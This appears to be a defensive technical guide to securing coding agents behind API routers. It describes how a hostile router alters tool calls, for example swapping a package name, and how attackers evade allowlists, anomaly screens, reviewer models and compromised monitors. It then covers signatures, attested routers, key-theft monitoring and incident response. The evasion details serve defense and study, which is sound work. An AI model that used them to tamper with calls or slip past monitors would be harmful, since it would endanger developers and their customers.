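These results are good, but the researchers generated the samples with their own scripts. In another test, an attacker who knew the gate's rules got past it every time by staying within them. The researchers therefore describe the gate as a coarse filter for obvious dangers. The gate also needs both lists, because the command to install `example-date` downloads from a trusted registry and would pass a check of domains alone.

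Fu and colleagues' allowlist did much worse, probably because it faced a wider range of attacks. It blocked only 30.8 to 44.1 per cent of the injected calls, depending on how the router altered the answer. This allowlist examines only shell commands, and only 277 of the 400 harmful calls (69 per cent) ran one, so even a perfect version could not have blocked the rest.

A gate is still worth having, because it is cheap and stops careless attackers. It cannot judge the code an agent writes.

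### Screening for unusual calls

Anomaly screening scores each tool call on how suspicious it looks. For example, it may check for patterns common in malicious shell commands or for arguments that resemble random characters. The team sets the score above which a call needs attention.

Liu and colleagues' screening caught 89 per cent of altered commands but only 50 per cent of altered package names at a threshold that flagged 6.7 per cent of harmless calls. It also caught 50.9 per cent of calls from simulated routers that tampered only under certain conditions. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1 per cent, it caught 43.5 per cent of the altered commands and almost none of the package names, since one missing letter doesn't make a package name look unusual.

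Altered code is even harder to detect. Luo and colleagues tried a filter that measures how surprising a piece of code is to a language model. With false alarms capped at 5 per cent, it flagged 30 per cent of the altered APPS solutions and 9 per cent of the altered Django patches. A set of fixed policy rules flagged none. Both methods did poorly because the altered code was valid and plausible.

Liu and colleagues' third measure was an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. It stores each request and response with the router's address, using about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. The log doesn't block anything, so it is useful only after a breach.

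### A second model as reviewer

A second model can judge an action by its likely effect, which a list of domains cannot do. Fu and colleagues copied the two-stage review that Claude Code uses:

1. The reviewer receives a short description of the task, the agent's recent tool calls and the call that is about to run.
2. In the first stage, it gives a quick verdict and leans strongly towards blocking.
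3. If it flags the call, a more thorough second stage considers exceptions. Overriding a block requires the user's explicit confirmation.
4. The agent executes the call only if it gets through the review.

The table compares the allowlist with reviewers connected directly to their providers. The last two columns cover the 1,200 runs in which the router replaced the model's whole answer.

| Check | Injected calls blocked, across four types of alteration | Injected calls blocked in 1,200 runs | Harmless actions blocked in the same runs |
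|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 30.8–44.1% | 419 | 231 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.8–64.4% | 773 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.1–62.1% | 745 | 74 |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 40.3–49.9% | 599 | 416 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.8–64.0% | 768 | 134 |

The best reviewer still let more than a third of the injected calls through, and most reviewers did worse when the researchers made the alterations harder to notice. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rarely blocked harmless actions, while Kimi-2.7 Code blocked more harmless actions than malicious ones under two of the four types of alteration.

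Some of the misses occurred because calls to edit an existing file never reached a reviewer, as Fu and colleagues found when they broke down the verdicts by tool. These made up 49 of the 400 calls, about 12 per cent. The one-line change that introduced a security flaw into Django in Luo and colleagues' study was an edit of this kind, so this review would not have checked it. A team that sets up a reviewer should make sure it receives file edits as well as shell commands.

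Fu and colleagues tested the allowlist and the reviewers separately, so their results don't show how much the two would block together. The two defenses have different weaknesses, so combining them would probably work better than using either alone.

### Why most blocks would be false alarms

In the 1,200 runs shown in the table, 231 of the allowlist's 650 blocks (35.5 per cent) stopped harmless actions. The researchers attacked every run. That share would be higher in ordinary use, because most runs would contain no attack but the allowlist would still block harmless actions.

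Suppose that a router attacks one run in 1,000. Nobody has measured the real rate, so this number is only an illustration. In a million runs:

- **Correct blocks:** The router attacks 1,000 runs, and the allowlist blocks 34.9 per cent of the injected calls, or about 349.
- **False blocks:** The allowlist wrongly blocked 231 actions in 1,200 runs, or 0.1925 per run. Over a million runs, that makes 192,500.
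- **Share of false blocks:** 192,500 ÷ (192,500 + 349) = 99.8 per cent.

A developer would thus see about 550 false alarms for every real attack that the allowlist stopped.

The calculation assumes that each attacked run contains one altered call and that both blocking rates from the experiment hold in ordinary work. The false-block rate is the less reliable of the two because it comes from recordings of only three bug fixes, each replayed 400 times. The 231 false blocks may be a few harmless commands counted repeatedly, in which case a team could remove most of them by adding a few entries to the list. However, the researchers counted only the calls before the injected one as harmless, and a complete run contains more calls that could be falsely blocked.

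Even with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which made the fewest false blocks, 99.0 per cent of blocks would be false at the same attack rate. The false share depends more on the attack rate than on the choice of check. If the router attacked one run in ten, the share would fall to about 85 per cent for the allowlist and 50 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A team behind a hostile router might well face a rate like that while most other teams face no attacks, and a team cannot easily tell which group it is in.

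A false alarm does little harm if the agent can finish the task another way. False alarms become dangerous when a developer has to approve each blocked action by hand and stops reading the prompts. It is better to run the check on ordinary work for a week or two and correct the list before letting it block anything.

### A signature on the tool calls

Proving where a tool call came from requires marking it before it reaches the router. Luo and colleagues designed sign-c, a scheme in which the provider signs the parts of a response that determine what the agent does. It works on the same principle as DKIM, a standard that lets a mail server sign an email so the recipient can detect changes made in transit.

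1. The provider reduces the response to a standard form. This contains the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the field that marks why the model stopped.
2. It calculates a hash, or fingerprint, of this form and another of the request it received.
3. It combines the two hashes with the session and turn numbers and signs the result with a private key.
4. The router forwards the response and the signature.
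5. A small program beside the agent, the verifier, does the same calculation with the request it sent and the response it received.
6. The verifier checks the signature with the provider's public key. If everything matches, it passes the tool calls to the agent. Otherwise it rejects them.

In the paper's notation, the provider signs

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s is the session, t the turn, q the request, c the tool calls and control fields, κ the reduction to standard form, and H the hash. The router doesn't have the private key, so it cannot produce a valid signature for a different b.

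The standard form allows honest routers to keep working, because a signature on the exact bytes would fail whenever one reformatted a response. Encrypting everything between agent and provider would avoid that problem, but the router could not then read the model's name, which it needs to know where to send the request.

The table applies the scheme to the agent that installs a date library for the online shop.

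| What reaches the verifier | Effect on the signed values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Install `example-dates`, exactly as the model wrote it | None | Pass |
| The same call with its fields in another order and extra spaces | None, because the standard form is the same | Pass |
| Install `example-date` | The hash of the tool calls changes | Fail |
| A genuine call from an earlier turn | The turn number doesn't match | Fail |
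| A genuine answer to a request that the router altered | The hash of the request doesn't match | Fail |
| The same call with a different explanation for the developer | None, because the signature doesn't cover the explanation | Pass |

Reordering the fields within a call is harmless, but reordering the calls themselves could change what happens, so the standard form preserves their sequence.

The limit in the last row is deliberate. A router could still rewrite the explanation to persuade a developer to run a command by hand. Agents that execute code from the model's text would need a version of the scheme that covers that text too.

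### Why a missing signature must count as a failure

Signatures protect against a hostile router only if the agent rejects unsigned responses. Otherwise, a router that cannot forge a signature could still remove it, change the tool call and claim that the provider doesn't sign its responses.

The verifier must therefore be configured in advance with the public key of each provider that signs its responses. It then rejects any unsigned response from those providers. The router can still block responses, but the developer will notice that the tool has stopped working.

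The key and the rule must not come through the router, which could replace them. If the developer's machine can reach the provider directly, the verifier can fetch them from the provider's own domain. Otherwise, the verifier's installation package has to include them, much as browsers ship with a list of sites that must use encryption. A developer who gets that package from the router's operator gets no protection from the verifier.

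### What the tests of signing showed

Luo and colleagues tested the scheme on New API, which they had also used in their attack experiments. They replayed 353 altered APPS solutions and 58 altered Django patches, and the verifier rejected all of them. In a separate test with AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that use tools, the verifier accepted all 694 unaltered responses. Signing, verification and encryption together added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to responses that took the model about 17.8 seconds, an increase of 0.0167 per cent.

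The rejections are unsurprising, since a standard signature fails whenever the signed content changes. The evidence that unaltered responses always pass is weaker, because zero failures in 694 responses is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.4 per cent. At that failure rate, if a router altered one response in 1,000, roughly four in five rejections could be false. The allowlist has the same base-rate problem. False rejections of signed responses would probably come from formatting bugs, though, which a provider can fix once it finds them.

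The tests covered reordered fields and changed spacing, but not responses that arrive in fragments or routers that convert between providers' formats. Many routers exist to do that conversion, so providers would have to test it before customers could rely on the scheme. The researchers also ran the signing program on their own router, and no model provider took part.

### A router whose operator cannot read the traffic

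In June 2026, Xie and colleagues proposed a different solution that needs no help from the provider. Their router, AEGIS, handles readable traffic only inside an enclave, a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The operator still manages accounts and billing but cannot see or change the messages.

The developer also needs to know which program runs in the enclave. The hardware can provide an attestation, a signed statement containing a hash of the exact program it loaded. AEGIS uses it as follows:

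1. The operator publishes the source code of the enclave program and records the release in a public log.
2. The developer, or an agent working for them, reviews the code, builds it and stores the resulting hash.
3. At the start of each session, a small program on the developer's machine requests an attestation. It checks the hardware's signature, compares the hash with the stored one, and confirms that the attestation belongs to this connection.
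4. Only then does it send the request. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
5. The enclave forwards the request to one of the provider addresses built into its program and returns the answer unchanged.

This proves that the messages passed through the program the developer reviewed. If that program forwards everything unchanged, the response is the one the provider sent. The protection also covers each fragment of a response as it arrives, which helps because some agents start to act before the response is complete. A signature at the end would come too late for these agents, unless the verifier held back the tool calls until it had checked the signature.

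AEGIS blocked all four kinds of router attack that Liu and colleagues described, including the theft of credentials from requests. It added about six milliseconds per request. However, the enclave passes messages on verbatim, so it cannot convert them between providers' formats.

The developer still has to trust several things:

- **The hardware.** The prototype runs on Amazon's enclave platform. Xie and colleagues leave aside attacks that extract secrets from a processor by measuring its physical behaviour.
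- **The review of the code.** The part that handles messages has only 851 lines, which makes a review feasible. When the researchers planted ten faults, one coding agent found all ten and another found eight, so a review can miss something.
- **The provider.** The enclave faithfully delivers a malicious answer if the provider sends one.

The operator also still learns the length and timing of messages, the provider used and the number of tokens.

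AEGIS is mainly useful for letting honest operators prove their honesty and for limiting the damage if somebody breaks into their servers. Dishonest operators have no reason to install it, but developers can then avoid routers that don't offer this proof.

Attested routers are already available commercially. Phala's *Attested routing* describes a gateway that issues a signed receipt for each request. The customer fetches the receipt after the response is complete. The documentation warns that a receipt marked "verified" proves nothing until the customer has checked its signature, the gateway's attestation, and the hashes of the request and response. An agent that executes tool calls before making those checks would discover tampering only after the calls had run.

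### What providers sign today

Some providers already sign parts of their responses, but mainly so that they can check them later themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September paper on technical controls for AI systems in use, compares the main services:

- **Anthropic** signs the blocks that contain Claude's reasoning, and its API checks the signature when the agent sends them back. According to Airia's *Your AI gateway is a skeleton key*, a software vendor's blog post, the signature doesn't cover ordinary text or tool calls.
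- **Google** attaches a signature to responses from its Gemini 3 models, including tool calls. Gemini 3 Pro refuses the next request if a required signature is missing.
- **OpenAI** can enforce the structure of a tool call but does not sign it.
- **Amazon Bedrock**, which offers models from several companies, keeps logs but does not sign individual calls.

Google comes closest, but its signature doesn't solve the router problem. Google checks the signature when the agent sends its next request, after the agent has executed the tool call. That request also passes through the router, which could interfere with it.

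As of September 2026, none of these four companies appears to offer a signature that an agent can check before it executes a tool call. Luo and colleagues reported the problem to the makers of New API and to agent vendors, including Anthropic. Their proposed fix would require a provider to add one signature to each response and publish its public key.

Liu and colleagues propose a similar signature that also covers the model's name. Including the name could reveal a router that secretly sends requests to a cheaper model from the same provider.

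### Are provider signatures the only solution?

Fu, Liu and Luo and their colleagues all conclude that providers need to sign their responses. Their case comes down to four steps:

1. An agent behind a router executes whatever response it receives.
2. A check for harmful actions cannot tell whether the model wrote a plausible one.
3. The router can change anything in the response that nobody has signed beforehand.
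4. Only the provider handles the response before the router does.

The evidence is strongest for proving where actions came from, though this conclusion doesn't hold for everyone. Every check for harm in these studies missed many altered calls or failed against an attacker who knew its rules.

A developer who connects directly to the provider doesn't use a router, so the first step doesn't apply. Luo and colleagues accept that a direct connection preserves response integrity, and object only that the developer loses the router's convenience. Connecting directly is the best option now for anyone who can do it, but many router users can't, and some companies need a router to manage their keys.

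AEGIS is an exception to the third step, because its operator cannot change the response even though nobody has signed it. Provider signatures are therefore necessary only with an ordinary router, whose operator can read and edit everything.

| Approach | Who has to act? | Can a router's operator alter a tool call unnoticed? | Can the operator read the traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | The developer | No, because there is no router | No |
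| Provider signature | The provider and the developer | No | Yes, unless the message is also encrypted |
| Attested router | The operator and the developer | No, if the hardware and the reviewed program are sound | Only lengths, timing and usage data |

Providers may also have little interest in signing, because many of the customers who would benefit most buy access through resellers, and a provider gains little by making resellers safer to use. Companies that run their own routers are more attractive customers and could ask for signatures in their contracts. Luo and colleagues point out that a provider can start alone, because the scheme protects its customers even if its competitors don't adopt it.

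Some attacks would still work even if every provider signed its responses. Signing a response doesn't hide secrets from a router, which reads the request before the provider signs anything. Luo and colleagues therefore add optional encryption that hides the message but leaves the model's name readable. A compromised provider could also sign malicious answers with its genuine key. Signatures wouldn't stop prompt injection either, because the model itself writes the resulting calls. Teams that can prove where every call came from will still need the imperfect checks for harm, and a sandbox for the calls those checks miss.

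## Monitoring API traffic and responding to a compromise

The checks described so far run before an agent acts. Monitoring is meant to catch attacks that get past those checks and thefts that never involve the agent. For example, if someone in another country uses a stolen model key, the agent receives nothing it could check.

### What each API can reveal

Every API that a coding agent uses leaves some trace that its owner can record.

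| API | What the team can record | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Key, caller's address, client program, model, number of calls, tokens, cost | A stolen model key |
| Router | Changes to routing, administrator logins, addresses it connects to | A redirected route or an intruder on the router |
| MCP server or documentation service | Tool descriptions, arguments of each tool call | A changed description, or data leaving in an argument |
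| Code host | Who uploaded a change and from where, edits to build workflows, new tokens | A stolen repository token |
| Package registry | Versions published under the team's name, packages the agent installed | A stolen publishing token or a swapped dependency |
| Extension marketplace | Version and fingerprint of each installed extension | A tampered extension |

Some of these records show how somebody uses a key, and others show what a service sends back, and a team needs both. If a hostile router changes the name of the date library in a tool call, the provider's log shows an ordinary request from the router's usual address at the usual cost. The team can find the change only by looking at what the agent received or installed. If a thief runs half a million requests on the shop's model key, the answers that the shop's agent gets don't change, so the theft appears only in the records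 of the key's use.

A sensible threshold depends on the action. Columbus Post describes a case from Cloudflare where attackers used a stolen token to request about 400 database dumps within an hour. Few teams have a reason to request that many dumps in an hour, but 400 calls in a minute may be normal for a busy model key.

Outgoing traffic from developers' machines is also worth recording. According to Techzine's *JetBrains plug-ins steal API keys from AI services*, the JetBrains plugins that stole API keys sent them over an unencrypted connection to one fixed address unrelated to any AI provider. The first versions appeared in late October 2025 and the latest on 10 June 2026. A firewall that logged or blocked connections to unfamiliar addresses could have exposed the plugins at any time in those seven months.

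### Two stolen keys, from the first test to mass use

*“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) traces what happened to two companies' keys after a break-in at a hosting platform. Read and McCarthy work at Wiz, which could see the activity on both keys. Until the theft, the companies had used the keys heavily from the platform's servers.

1. **The test.** Within 30 minutes of the theft, somebody sent a single request with each key from a home internet address. It was part of a one-minute sweep that tested stolen keys from several organisations. The request asked for Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, and then for Opus 5.5, which worked.
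2. **The quiet days.** Both keys then received only 14 to 120 calls a day from the same small program. The calls on the two keys came about a minute apart, so Read and McCarthy think one automated job was checking that the keys still worked.
3. **The survey.** Four days after the test, somebody tried key A on one model after another, from dozens of addresses. A few hours later a script looked up the account's usage limits, and the mass traffic began 22 seconds after that.
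4. **The flood.** Key A received about 800,000 calls over the next 30 hours, until its owner dealt with the problem. Key B received about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, seven days after the theft.

Infobae also reports that the flood of calls made with key B all came from one address and that the key had restrictions. It doesn't specify the restrictions, but they evidently didn't stop strangers from using the key or prevent more than a million successful calls.

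The average rates follow from these totals:

- **Key A:** 800,000 ÷ 30 = about 26,700 calls an hour, or 444 a minute.
- **Key B:** 1,700,000 ÷ 13 = about 130,800 calls an hour, or 2,180 a minute.
- **Quiet days:** 120 ÷ 24 = at most 5 calls an hour.

Key A's traffic rose more than 5,000-fold from the busiest quiet day. The jump would have been smaller if the company had kept using the key heavily while the thief used it.

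### When each alarm would have gone off

Read and McCarthy don't report which alarms the two companies had, so the table shows when four common ones should have gone off, assuming a steady call rate during each flood. The volume alarm in this example goes off when calls within an hour reach 10,000 above normal.

| Alarm | Key A | Key B |
|---|---|---|
| Use from a new address | Within 30 minutes of the theft | Within 30 minutes of the theft |
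| Canary credential stored beside the key | Probably in the same sweep | Probably in the same sweep |
| Volume alarm | After four days, 23 minutes into the flood | After seven days, 5 minutes into the flood |
| Daily usage report | Up to a day into the flood, after as many as 640,000 calls | Possibly after the flood had ended |

The new-address alarm does best because requests with these keys had always come from the platform's servers, so even a single call from a home connection was unusual. The alarm would have given the owners four days to revoke key A and seven days to revoke key B before the expensive requests began.

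This alarm has to compare each request with the addresses that the key's owner uses. A list of known criminal addresses is little help. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign that used a different address for almost every request, with more than 220 addresses used against one target. The alarm also works badly for a key that developers carry on laptops, because every hotel and home network looks new. A team can solve this by sending all its requests through one fixed address. If the provider supports it, the team should then block requests from all other addresses, because an alarm still needs somebody to respond, even at night.

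Whether the volume alarm goes off depends heavily on its threshold. If key A's owner had set it at 50,000 calls above normal, the average flood of 26,700 calls an hour would not have triggered it. A busy company might well choose a threshold that high to avoid false alarms.

Two signals that are easier to monitor would also have helped. The first is sudden requests for models the key's owner has never used, which are worth investigating. On key A, they began hours before the flood. The second is the share of calls that fail, which was about 10 per cent on key A and possibly as high as 40 per cent on key B.

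### Misuse that a volume alarm misses

Thieves know that owners watch for spikes in API use. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026), which reports findings by Google and its subsidiary Mandiant, describes one group that tested stolen keys with requests small enough not to trigger alerts. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026), also from Help Net Security, describes a criminal tool called MONST3R-AI. Its buyers load it with stolen keys and set a budget cap before it starts scanning for targets. A low cap could keep each key's use close to its normal level for weeks.

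A flood of API requests can be too fast for a person to stop, so only an automatic limit can respond to it. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* cites a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which a thief sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service slowed them down.

The number of calls also poorly predicts the bill. A thief who supplied a resale service called Jet Night made just over 500,000 calls and cost the victim nearly a million dollars, or about two dollars a call. The floods on keys A and B came to 2.5 million calls, which Wiz valued at more than 100,000 dollars, or at least four cents a call. An alarm that counted calls would have ranked the cheaper theft as five times larger. Teams should watch tokens or cost as well, preferably comparing them with their own past usage. TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key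 turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that a small team that normally paid 180 dollars a month was charged 82,000 in two days. Any alarm based on the team's usual bill would have gone off, provided the cost figures arrived promptly.

### Canary credentials as a detector

A canary credential is a key with no useful permissions that the team plants beside its real keys, with an alert for any attempt to use it. Any use means that someone has stolen it, so the team doesn't have to decide what normal use looks like. Putting a different canary in each place (the hosting platform, the router, the build settings) also shows which of them leaked.

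Thieves often try newly found keys quickly. The security company Entro left working Amazon keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit, and the first calls using them arrived 9 to 17 minutes later, according to Cyber Security News. Automated programs search these public sites all day, so a canary key in a private store may take longer to trigger an alert after a break-in.

A canary also has to look worth stealing. When an intruder broke into the hosting platform Railway in October 2026, the platform's logs recorded searches for variables whose names matched AI providers' keys, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. The intruder would probably have overlooked a canary with a vague name.

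A canary does not trigger if the attacker saves it for later, takes only the key beside it, or alters API responses without stealing anything. Canaries are still the best value of the alarms discussed here because they cost almost nothing and rarely give false alarms.

### Does the API serve the model it advertises?

A router can charge for an expensive model and send the requests to a cheap one. A single answer seldom gives this away, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. A large set of answers can, because each model has its own habits. A tester compares them as follows:

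1. Choose some prompts that have many acceptable answers.
2. Send each prompt many times straight to the official provider, and record the answers.
3. Send the same prompts through the router with the same settings.
4. Work out how likely a difference as large as the observed one would be if both sets came from the same model.

Suppose the tester asks for a colour 100 times on each route. The official service answers "blue" 60 times and the router 38 times. To see whether this could be chance, the tester splits all 200 answers at random into two groups of 100 and repeats this thousands of times. The groups' counts of "blue" differ by 22 or more in about 3 of every 1,000 splits, so the two routes probably don't serve the same model in the same way. In practice, testers use many prompts and compare whole passages of text.

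A difference doesn't prove fraud, because the provider may have updated the model between the two rounds or the router may add its own standing instructions. The test also needs trustworthy answers for comparison, which many router users cannot get because they have no direct access. If the developer has published the model for download, a tester can run a copy instead.

The method is much weaker against altered responses. Luo and colleagues tried a version called Model Equality Testing on their own tampering router. The test flagged 90.0 per cent of runs in which the router had altered the request, but only 54.2 per cent of those in which it had altered the response. They had designed these altered responses to be harder to notice, and the wording still resembled the genuine model's. The test also examines the text and not the tool calls, so changing one letter in a package name has almost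 no effect on the result.

Luo and colleagues set the test to flag 5 per cent of honest runs by mistake. A team that tested an honest router every week would therefore get two or three false alarms a year, and should repeat the test before accusing anyone. Repeating the test doesn't help against a router that tampers only with certain sessions. The test is useful for catching a reseller that gives every customer a cheaper model, but a passing result isn't a reason to let an agent run commands through a reseller.

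### A monitor that does not depend on the API it watches

Many routers have a dashboard that shows requests, costs and errors. It is useful for finding faults, but it is not evidence that the router is trustworthy, because whoever controls the router also controls what the dashboard shows. They can also control what an AI monitor reports if the monitor reaches its model through the router. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, a built-in reviewer failed for this reason.

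Independence also helps keep monitoring available. If a monitoring agent uses the same model key as the coding agents, it will stop when the provider blocks that key for suspected abuse, which is when the team needs it most.

A better arrangement takes each record from somewhere the watched service cannot edit:

- The provider's own usage log, which the team reads with a separate credential that cannot make model requests.
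- The firewall on the team's network, which records where agents connect.
- The package registry's public list of versions, which a small program compares with the releases the team made.

A reseller's customers cannot get the provider's log, because the account belongs to the reseller or to someone further along the chain. They have only their own records.

Outsiders sometimes notice a compromise before the affected company does. On 30 October 2026, the hosting platform Northflank learned of its break-in from a Wiz alert at 11:43 UTC. Northflank's engineers looked at the alert a minute later and made their first repair at 12:02, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026).

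A lack of alerts can mean that nothing is wrong or that the monitor has stopped working. A team can test the monitor by using one of its own canaries every month and checking that somebody receives the alert.

### Responding in the right order

Customers usually hear about a break-in too late to prevent the first misuse. According to KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026), the first public notice came almost two hours after the alert. The advice to assume that intruders had decrypted every variable came 18 minutes after that notice. The thieves in Wiz's two cases needed only 30 minutes to test the stolen keys. But mass use took days to start, so customers who act on the day they hear the news may still avoid most of the cost.

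1. **Cut the route.** Stop the agents and block the suspect router, MCP server or address at the firewall. This comes first because a new key sent through a hostile router is a stolen key. Copy the logs before shutting anything down, provided it takes minutes and not hours.
2. **Revoke keys and sessions at the issuer.** Start with credentials that can publish software, then those that can change code.
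3. **Check that the old keys fail.** Send one harmless request with each and make sure that the service rejects the key itself. A network error proves nothing.
4. **Find what the agent produced.** List every commit (a saved change to the code), build and release from the period of exposure.
5. **Review or rebuild it.**
6. **Notify users.** If customers are already running a bad release, do this immediately, even if the other steps are unfinished.

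People often try to revoke a stolen API key by replacing the value stored at their host. *Des clés API d’IA utilisées sans autorisation* (menow.fr) points out that this leaves the old key valid at the company that issued it. The application works again with its new key, but the thief can keep using the old one.

A team should also revoke more than keys. The Railway intruder took tokens for 1,852 users' linked accounts, including some for GitHub. Help Net Security's account of the Google findings mentions attackers who created extra accounts to keep their access, including one that posed as an internal tool for reducing bills. A team should therefore delete any account, key or linked application it doesn't recognise. After a break-in at a router, it should revoke every provider's key, any cloud permissions and the connections to MCP servers. A router can hold all of these, according to eSecurity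 Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*.

Testing the old keys takes a few minutes and catches serious mistakes, such as Cline's deletion of the wrong token. Attackers broke into the platform Zeabur twice in 2026. Cybernews' *Vibe coding platform Zeabur collapses after back-to-back breaches expose 3.2M records* (2026) reports that Zeabur believes credentials stolen in August may have enabled the October attack, which exposed more than 3.2 million records of environment variables.

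The usage logs are worth keeping even after the danger has passed, because they may be used to determine who pays for the unauthorised use. Railway estimated the unauthorised use of its customers' AI keys at $740,000. When iTnews reported this, Amazon and Google had begun issuing refunds, but OpenRouter was enforcing its no-refund rule. Railway promised to cover any of these charges that the providers would not refund.

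### Tracing what the agent produced

Suppose the online shop learns that its router has been altering answers. The period of exposure starts at the earliest moment the attacker could have controlled the router, which may be weeks before anyone noticed. If nobody can establish that moment, the team has to count from the day it started using the router.

The team then works forwards from the agent's changes to the software that customers received. It should look for those changes in the code host's record of uploads. The author and date inside a commit are less reliable, because whoever creates the commit can set both. The search is easy if the agent had its own account. If the agent worked under a developer's name, all of that developer's changes during the period are suspect.

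For each suspect commit, the team lists the builds that included it and the releases that came from those builds. It also checks which packages the agent installed, since a bad package can affect a build even if the team's own code contains nothing suspicious. If the build system records the source and dependencies of everything it produces, the team can look this information up. Without such records, it is safest to assume that every build since the start of the exposure is affected.

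When both the source code and the build machine were exposed, the team has to review the source first, then rebuild the program on a clean machine with packages it has checked. The review can find a weakness that an altered answer put into the code, but it won't find malware that the compromised machine added to the finished program. Rebuilding gets rid of that malware but reproduces any weakness still in the source, which is why the review comes first.

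If the exposure was short, discarding the agent's changes may be better than reviewing them. Reviewers miss many flaws, as Braz and colleagues' experiment showed, and an agent connected directly to its provider could redo a few days of small repairs fairly quickly. Discarding the changes gets harder with time, because colleagues build on them.

If the logs contain an unexpected command, or the team can't trust them, the team should also wipe the developer's machine and set it up again.

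### Why removing a malicious package is not enough

Deleting a malicious package doesn't recover the credentials it copied. Unit 42 warns that credentials stolen through self-spreading npm packages could supply illicit resellers for years. Those packages also infect other software the victim builds, so a developer who uninstalls the original may already have passed the infection on to customers.

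Repairing a vulnerable program has the same limit. The security company CloudSEK described a campaign from 9 to 19 November 2026 in which criminals took more than 50,000 credentials, including nearly 3,000 keys for AI services, from over 19,000 servers. They got in through a flaw that had been public for almost a year. Owners who install the fix now will keep out the next intruder, but ETN's *Tekoäly varasti 50 000 digitaalista avainta* reports CloudSEK's advice that they must also replace their credentials and search their servers for signs of unauthorised use.

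A useful notice to customers should therefore say that the bad version is gone, name the affected versions and the hours they were available, list the credentials the software could have read, and explain how to look for anything it left behind. Northflank sent its broad warning before it knew how the attackers had got in. Some customers probably spent an afternoon replacing keys that nobody had taken, but waiting for the full investigation could have exposed others to a flood like the one on key B.
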